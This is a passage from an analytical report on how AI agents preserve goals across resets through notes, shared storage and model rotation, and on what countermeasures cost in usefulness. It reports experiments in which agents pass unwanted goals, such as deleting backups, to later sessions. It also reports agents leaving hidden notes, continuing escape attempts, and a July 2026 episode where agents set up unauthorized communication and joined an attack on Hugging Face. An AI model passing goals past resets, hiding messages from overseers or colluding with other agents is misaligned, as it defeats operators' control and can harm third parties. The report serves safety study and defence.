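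Many agents meet all three conditions by design. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes coding agents that keep drafts and other working material outside the context so they can resume after it resets. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that stored high-level goals reduce drift, and that a shared memory of goals can coordinate agents that would otherwise act separately. If an operator resets such an agent for safety, the agent's software is designed to undo the reset.

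The web agent's mild edits serve as notes that it leaves and finds automatically, because each edit changes the page and a later run has to read the page to continue the work. The page shows the direction of the edits but not the reason for them, such as keeping customers from noticing a charge. Recording the reason would take something more explicit, perhaps a comment in the page's source code, which a later run might never open.

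Even a small chance of finding a note adds up over many runs. If a note stays in place for twenty later runs, and each run has a 10% chance of coming across it, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

### Goals passed from one session to the next

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reported that Apollo Research had found an early version of Claude Opus 4 leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself, in attempts that probably would not have worked in practice. Das and colleagues have since measured how often such notes work in newer models.

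Each test had two sessions. In the first, a prompt gave the agent an unwanted goal that it could not yet carry out, usually because it lacked a tool or permission. The agent also had an ordinary task and a memory tool, described only as a way to add notes that survive resets. The second session used a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, but now the unwanted action was possible. In one scenario, the goal was to soften an angry email that the user had dictated word for word, and only the second agent could send email. A run counted as a success if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out.

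The researchers built 20 scenarios and tested 11 models. Half of the scenarios involved plainly harmful actions, such as deleting the only off-site backup, and the other half involved actions that were wrong in their context. The pooled results exclude Claude Fable 5 because the provider's safety filters blocked it in 15 scenarios.

When the prompt stated the goal explicitly, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell to 18% with a weaker prompt that described only what the agent valued and believed, without naming a goal or suggesting that it save anything. Every model still succeeded in at least one scenario. In control runs with neither prompt, no second agent took the unwanted action, although the first agents could write to memory freely.

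When the goal was explicit, plainly harmful goals passed in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for the others. The models' own judgment seems to have provided some protection, but not enough to rely on.

The researchers then removed the memory tools and left only a file system that persisted between sessions. Across the same 156 combinations of scenario and model, success fell from 71% to 11%. The first agents still left information, writing the goal to a file in 74% of sessions. The table shows results for the three conditions in this test, counting a scenario if the event happened in at least one of eight runs.

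| Without memory tools | Scenarios per model, out of 20 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent wrote the goal to a file | 13.1 | – |
| The second agent opened the file | 6.4 | 49% |
| The second agent acted on it | 4.4 | 69% |

Finding the file was the main obstacle. The software loads persistent memory into every new session, so an agent sees a note there without searching, but it has to come across a file during other work. Success rates also differed widely between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash still succeeded in all but one of the scenarios where it had succeeded with memory, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none of its 15.

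The 11% may understate what is possible over a long project, because each note could be found in only one later session. The researchers also reused prompts they had developed for agents with memory tools and did not search for better ones.

Another defense kept the memory but had a language model screen each new note. Success in the 156 combinations fell from 71% to 34%. Screening worked better against plainly harmful goals than against goals that were wrong only in context, probably because the screening model was given only the note.

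### Delay and a change of model

In the basic test, the second session immediately follows the first. To see whether a goal could last longer, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 sessions of unrelated work between the two, in ten combinations of model and scenario. The unrelated sessions added substantially to the memory in eight of these combinations. In five of those eight, the goal remained almost as effective as a freshly planted note throughout, in some cases among roughly 58 kilobytes of other notes.

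The three that faded had the highest harm ratings in this test. One lost its effect after a later session added a warning about it. In another, the next session checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as suspicious. The third declined as other notes piled up, without any session explicitly rejecting it.

The sessions in between could add notes but not delete them, which made the notes more likely to survive. Still, the result shows that agents rarely objected to the five lasting goals. If each session had even a 5% chance of disabling a note, the note would have survived 100 sessions only about 0.6% of the time.

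A goal can also pass to a different model, which matters for model rotation. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a goal from its own earlier session in one of eight runs, but in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written the note. The researchers found 12 cases in which a model acted more often on another model's notes than on its own. Most of these models almost always acted on a note that the researchers planted, but had been less likely to write one themselves.

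Rotating between models could make this worse. Suppose model A leaves a usable note 90% of the time and acts on one 10% of the time, while model B leaves one 10% of the time and acts on one 90% of the time. Either model working alone passes a goal to its next session 9% of the time. If they alternate, the goal passes from A to B 81% of the time and from B to A 1% of the time, for an average of 41%, compared with 9% without rotation.

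The second agents did not seem to plan very carefully. They attempted the unwanted action in 72% of replays where circumstances suited it, but also in 32% of those where circumstances did not. An agent that had fully adopted the goal might have waited for a better moment. Many seem to have followed an inherited note much as they would follow an instruction. Such compliance is enough to restore consistency, even if the later run doesn't share the earlier run's values.

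### What a prompted goal can show

The 58% figure comes from prompts chosen because they produced the behavior, so it does not estimate how often deployed agents pass on unwanted goals. For each combination of model and scenario, an automated search tried up to six rounds of eight new prompts, stopping early if one worked in at least half of its runs. The researchers then ran the best prompt unchanged eight more times, so the reported rates don't simply reflect lucky runs during the search. Some of the explicit prompts also hinted that the goal had to reach later sessions.

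Das and colleagues say they claim only that the behavior can occur, not that it is frequent. The experiment shows that current models can complete the whole sequence, and the control runs show that the memory tool and the scenarios alone don't produce it. Because each model had its own prompt search, a difference between two models may mean only that a good prompt was harder to find for one of them.

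The results do not include how often a session starts with such a goal. If it were one in a thousand, and the goal was then passed on 58% of the time, about one session in 1,700 would lead to an unwanted action later. That rate would be negligible for one furniture shop but not for a service that runs a million sessions a day. The calculation also assumes that an opportunity to act on the goal always arises eventually, as the researchers arranged in advance.

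The experiment doesn't test goals that come from training, which might behave differently from prompted ones. Only the first agent had the goal, so the second could get it only from a note. If training had put the goal in the weights, every copy would already have it. Notes would then matter less for preserving the goal and more for recording progress, such as which edits earlier copies had made and which remained.

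### Shared notes in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory's staged scenarios. In a set of cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents could all reach a shared internal service for installing software, and they used it to exchange notes. Nobody had given them a goal of communicating. Similar exchanges had begun in May, during training.

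In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and warns that these agents made mistakes.

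Agents also began leaving notes again after the earlier ones were wiped on July 6, when OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy because of a security problem. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7 and confirms that agents had established a new exchange by July 8. According to METR, the agent that started the main exchange that day did not know that others had begun one about five hours earlier, so the practice seems to have arisen twice within hours of the restart.

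The people handling the security problem did not yet understand the significance of the exchange, so the wipe was not a deliberate test of clearing notes. The replacement service was again open to all the agents. The episode shows that erasing a shared place's contents can fail when the place remains, but it provides little evidence about what separate places would have achieved.

The exchange may have returned so quickly because the agents' weights still held a habit of looking for notes, which erasing the notes did not change. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents responsible had been trained while the earlier exchange existed. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and it believes the habit grew out of training agents to work together on other tasks.

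OpenAI explains that such exchanges often began when one agent left a file for its own use. Other agents noticed the file and realized they could use the same place to communicate. The grid agents left useful trails unintentionally, whereas these agents began to cooperate deliberately after finding similar traces.

The three conditions help explain the scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority needed to leave notes or find them. Many participants also faced the same obstacle, which gave them a common reason to cooperate even though their assignments were nominally separate. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed.

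Similar models may also need less explanation from one another. METR observed that agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense on their own, possibly because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Copies that tend to agree without communicating can coordinate more closely with a few words.

Some agents that found the exchange adopted goals from other agents, and some refused to take part. But among 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. These agents had already chosen to stay, so the figure doesn't show how a typical agent would respond to such notes. The main model was also an internal research model, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it uses in its public products.

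### Making restoration harder

An operator can reduce the number of places where several runs can both read and write. The benefit grows quickly with the number of agents. If 1,200 agents share one such place, 719,400 pairs could exchange information. Dividing the agents into 120 groups of ten, each with its own place, leaves 5,400 pairs, less than 1% of the original number.

Finding every shared place is difficult because agents can write to services that nobody thinks of as storage. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the software service from that research environment and began building more isolated workspaces. Das and colleagues doubt that operators can generally go that far, since useful agents need places to keep their work.

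To deal with what earlier runs have left behind, the operator creates a fresh workspace for each episode from a known starting point and copies in only the approved results of previous work. This is more thorough than resetting the agent alone. METR points out that in the July incident, resetting an agent's workspace would restore its own memory to an earlier state but leave its posted messages in place.

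The furniture company can easily supply a new folder every Monday and strip comments from the source code, but it can't supply a fresh website, because the changed page is the product of the work. It could, however, rebuild the page each week from the original version and have the editor reapply only the edits worth keeping. The editor would have to decide again whether to move the delivery link. The next run could still infer a direction from the edits that survive, but the editor would need a reason to keep each one.

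The remaining option is to train later runs to question what they inherit. Current models may be too ready to continue what an earlier copy began. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 generally avoided starting attempts to escape the company's control, but would usually continue an attempt if it believed it had already started one. The company attributed this to the model deferring too much to the user, which in these cases was a past instance of itself.

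Das and colleagues propose training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to examine rather than orders to carry out. The notes that faded during the 100 sessions suggest that this can work. A single agent can protect all later ones by recording a warning. OpenAI is similarly training its models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them.

Agents could also distrust notes too much. The web agent should not ignore the editor's rule about showing the delivery charge just because an earlier session recorded it. The company could keep the editor's rules in a store that agents can't change and have agents treat everything else as information. An agent reading a note written by an agent would then know that it was not an order, but would still have to judge whether its advice was sound.

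Das and colleagues also suggest checking, before an agent takes a consequential action, whether its current task justifies that action, regardless of what earlier notes recommend. An agent told to correct spelling mistakes would fail this check if it tried to move the delivery link, but an agent told to raise clicks would probably pass, because moving the link does raise clicks.

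## What the measures cost in usefulness

Notes can carry an unwanted goal from one session to the next, but they also let an agent finish a job too long for a single session. An operator who removes them for safety also loses some of the agent's ability to do these long jobs. The loss is small for short jobs and grows with how much each session's work depends on earlier sessions.

### How long agents can work

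The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, and if that continued, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, around August 2027.

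The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) points out that most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates.

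Agents do less well on everyday work than METR's chart suggests. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days. Suppose the furniture company wants to move its orders to a new database. On the third day, whoever does the work needs to know which records have moved, which approach failed on the first day, and why an old price field is still there. The half-converted database shows only which records have moved. Somebody undid the failed approach, so it left no trace, and a newcomer might delete the price field without knowing that the invoices depend on it. An agent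 may work much faster, but without the same information it has to work things out again or guess.

### Small losses multiply

An agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps finishes a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if any failure ruins the job and nobody corrects errors.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically never |
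| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The same arithmetic applies to time horizons if failures occur at a steady rate. An agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 9 hours and less than 2% of 160-hour projects.

Agents can do much better if they notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. To notice a mistake, the agent needs something to compare its work with, such as an automatic test, which works even if the agent has forgotten everything. Where no test exists, the agent needs a record of what it was trying to do.

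Handovers between sessions also lose information, and the losses can compound. Suppose the agent restarts every working day and its notes pass on 95% of what the next session needs. After 20 handovers, or about a month, 36% of the original information remains. If the notes kept 99%, 82% would remain. This assumes that each set of notes is based only on the one before. If every session can also read the original records, Friday's session can still find a detail that Tuesday's summary left out, and the loss doesn't compound.

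With no notes at all, the agent has to catch up by studying the unfinished work. Suppose this takes a tenth of the time the work itself took, and each session lasts 8 hours. On the second day, the agent spends 48 minutes catching up. After *n* sessions, the project has advanced by

80 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) hours

Under these assumptions, an agent that is reset without notes would make about 70 hours of progress in 20 sessions instead of 160. The project would never get past 80 hours, because by then the agent would need the whole session to catch up.

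### Clearing the context but keeping a checkpoint

Resets can also improve an agent's work, because old search results and failed attempts make it harder for a language model to find what matters. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe CORAL, a design that gives agents two extra tools. One keeps a checkpoint, a short record of the agent's plan, the parts it has finished and the facts it has confirmed. The other clears everything else and starts a new episode from the agent's instructions, the task and the checkpoint. The agent decides when to reset.

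The researchers compared these agents with ordinary ones, which had the same web search tools but kept everything in a single growing context. They used 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 150 from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions take many searches to answer.

| Model and test | Single growing context | With CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, GAIA | 60.2% | 65.0% |
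| Claude Sonnet 4, BrowseComp | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training with CORAL, GAIA | – | 42.8% |

The small Qwen model gained almost nothing from the tools alone because it often misused them. Most of its later improvement came from imitating runs by Claude Sonnet 4.

On one BrowseComp question, the ordinary agent settled on a wrong answer to an early part and could no longer find the mistake among 42 search results. The agent with a checkpoint had recorded each part after confirming it, and it recovered.

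After training, the Qwen model cleared its context only about once in five runs, down from four times per run. It had learned to write better checkpoints, so it collected less clutter. Zhu and colleagues add that a reset discards history an agent could use to fix an earlier mistake. Their main comparisons introduced the checkpoint and the reset together, so they don't show what a reset alone would do. Without a checkpoint, though, the agent would have to start the question again after a reset.

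The final stage of training also weakened the reset as a safety measure. Every earlier episode of a run received credit for the final answer, so training reinforced writing any note that helped the agent after a reset. Training therefore optimized the agent's behavior across resets and gave it a reason to prepare for them.

### Ten days of work from files

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe an agent at the software company Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. A person checked on it once a day. Its main session woke at intervals, read the state of the project from files, decided what to do next and wrote the new state back, which the software required before the session could end. Over 211 wake-ups, the agent had its context reset 47 times and resumed from the files each time.

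What the agent learned early on also changed its later behavior, although its weights stayed the same. In one case, a worker session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped too soon, which risked leaving a machine idle. Every worker's instructions then included a rule against stopping early. When a worker did so again, the software began to enforce the rule, and the problem did not return.

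The agent reproduced the result. Nijkamp and colleagues call their project an existence proof rather than a benchmark, since it was a single deployment. Still, imposing those 47 resets as a safety measure would have achieved very little, because the agent's plans and lessons were all in the files.

Notes can also become less reliable over time. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 to 200 sessions of work and questioned the agents at intervals. Their 400 runs covered six settings, such as software planning and personal schedules, with ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy generally fell, at a rate that depended on the memory system. Sometimes the agent had dropped a detail while rewriting its notes, and sometimes similar entries kept it from finding the right one. Agents also gave answers that were out of date.

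Questions about the history of a value were especially difficult. An agent might correctly give the current price of a bench but not the number of times the price had changed, even with the full history in its context. Neither more memory nor fewer resets would fix this.

The study also found a drawback that applies to model rotation. When the researchers replaced the model that maintained a memory, the memory lost facts it had kept until then, as measured against matching runs without a replacement. The replacement hardly affected memories that the agent searches and no model maintains. An operator who rotates models could therefore reduce the loss by keeping searchable records instead of a summary that each new model rewrites. The finding that inferred rules can make agents do worse than raw records alone also supports this approach.

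### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with a short optimization horizon does not learn strategies from their long-term results. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, because only ordinary training maximizes the total over all steps. Whether this is a real loss depends on how well the reward matches what the designers want. In their programming task, the models with less measured reward wrote better code. In Go, the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so a lower reward means worse play.

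The MONA paper's example of what the method would miss is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and only later understood how good it was. An overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. For the furniture company, the equivalent might be a page layout that looks wrong to the editor but helps customers choose the right bench. MONA gives up such discoveries along with harmful tricks, because the overseer can't see why either would work. It can still produce better plans than people would, since people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have thought of.

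In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance, and they recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them. They expected this trade-off to change as systems became more capable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the stakes have risen since then, though it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented it.

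### The five measures by type of task

The table compares how much each measure reduces an agent's usefulness in three types of task. M marks a measured loss, usually from a somewhat different task, and J marks a judgement based on how the measure works.

| Measure | A single question | A bounded coding job | A month-long research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting between episodes | Very little: most Bing users had their answer within five turns (M) | Little if the job fits in one episode; otherwise the agent may repeat failed attempts (J) | Most of what the agent has learned, unless notes preserve it (J) |
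| Limiting memory | The user's preferences and earlier questions (J) | Lessons from similar jobs, which helped agents with new tasks (M, on household, shopping and science tasks) | Details of early results and the reasons for early decisions (J) |
| Model rotation | Nothing, unless a weaker model answers (J) | Some skill, and the time it takes to read a handover (J) | Facts in a summary that each new model has to maintain (M, in simulated sessions) |
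| Randomized objective | The answer itself, if the objective drawn doesn't fit the question (J) | Changes that pay off only after many steps, if the objective changes at every step (M, in simple simulated environments) | Most long lines of work, unless each draw lasts for months (J) |
| Separating planning from execution | Almost nothing (J) | Jobs whose plan has to change midway: CaMeL cost 22 percentage points on average (M, on maintenance tasks) | Unexpected leads that the approved plan didn't allow for, and time spent waiting for approval (J) |

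The last column contains the largest losses, but its only measured entry comes from a simulation. The Salesforce project comes closest to a real case, but it ran for ten days with its memory intact.

Suppose the best of four models completes 90% of coding jobs and the other three complete 75% each. If the four take equal turns, they complete about 79% on average. Compared with using only the best model, the company loses about 11 percentage points, even if none of the four has a bad habit.

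Random objectives suit ordinary requests poorly, because someone who asks for a repaired order form wants only that. They make more sense for an operator with several lasting aims. Even then, if the furniture company draws one of its five objectives each week, each gets about ten weeks a year, and a project that needs four weeks in a row will rarely get them. In the extreme case where the draws cancel all selection (*p* = *q*), the company gets only the edits its staff would have made anyway.

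### Commercial pressure for persistent agents

AI companies want agents that can work for longer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Its agents are still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Even so, some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If a tenth of the agents' work went to catching up after resets, that would waste up to $2,300 a day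 for one researcher, and a company would want a clear safety benefit in return.

However, a long context is also expensive, because an ordinary agent rereads its whole history at every turn. On GAIA, the trained Qwen model with CORAL read about 136,000 tokens per run, while the untrained model with a single growing context read about 1.08 million. Part of the saving came from the trained model's notes, which kept it from repeating searches. A company that only wanted to save money would therefore have its agent keep good notes and clear the context when it became cluttered.

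Customers also want continuity, as Microsoft found when users objected to Bing's five-turn limit. A web agent that had to relearn the furniture company's business every Monday would probably lose customers to one that remembered it. An operator could keep the resets more easily for work that doesn't need memory.

### Work that needs no continuity

An agent can do a job well without continuity if its instructions contain everything it needs and somebody can judge the result on its own. Examples are translating the delivery page and repairing an order form, if a test shows whether the repair works.

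Even a large job may qualify if its parts don't depend on one another. Checking 5,000 product pages for a missing delivery charge could take a person weeks, but a fresh agent can check each page without knowing what the others found.

Having no memory helps with some work. The Salesforce agent sent its plans and evidence to reviewers that had no conversation history. Thirty reviews produced seven critical findings. One reviewer noticed that a new set of tasks would let a model satisfy the automatic check without solving the problem. A reviewer that had helped write the plan might have shared the plan's assumptions.

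An operator can also divide a long project so that only part of it needs continuity. In the Salesforce project, 438 worker sessions did individual jobs from written instructions, while the main session used the project files to decide what to do next. The workers could forget everything once they had reported their results, but a person or part of the system still had to choose the next job based on the earlier ones.

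Research is hard to divide completely because each result affects what is worth trying next, and often no automatic test can identify the best choice. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. A fresh agent can test whether a program works, but to judge whether last week's change of direction was wise, it needs to know what the project had already tried and why.

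The furniture company's website needs some continuity, but the agent doesn't have to provide all of it. Finding out whether customers respond to the same photographs in spring and autumn takes at least a year of sales records. The company could keep those records itself and give a fresh agent the relevant ones for each edit. The editor would have to decide which records are relevant, which takes time and some knowledge of what the agent is trying to learn.
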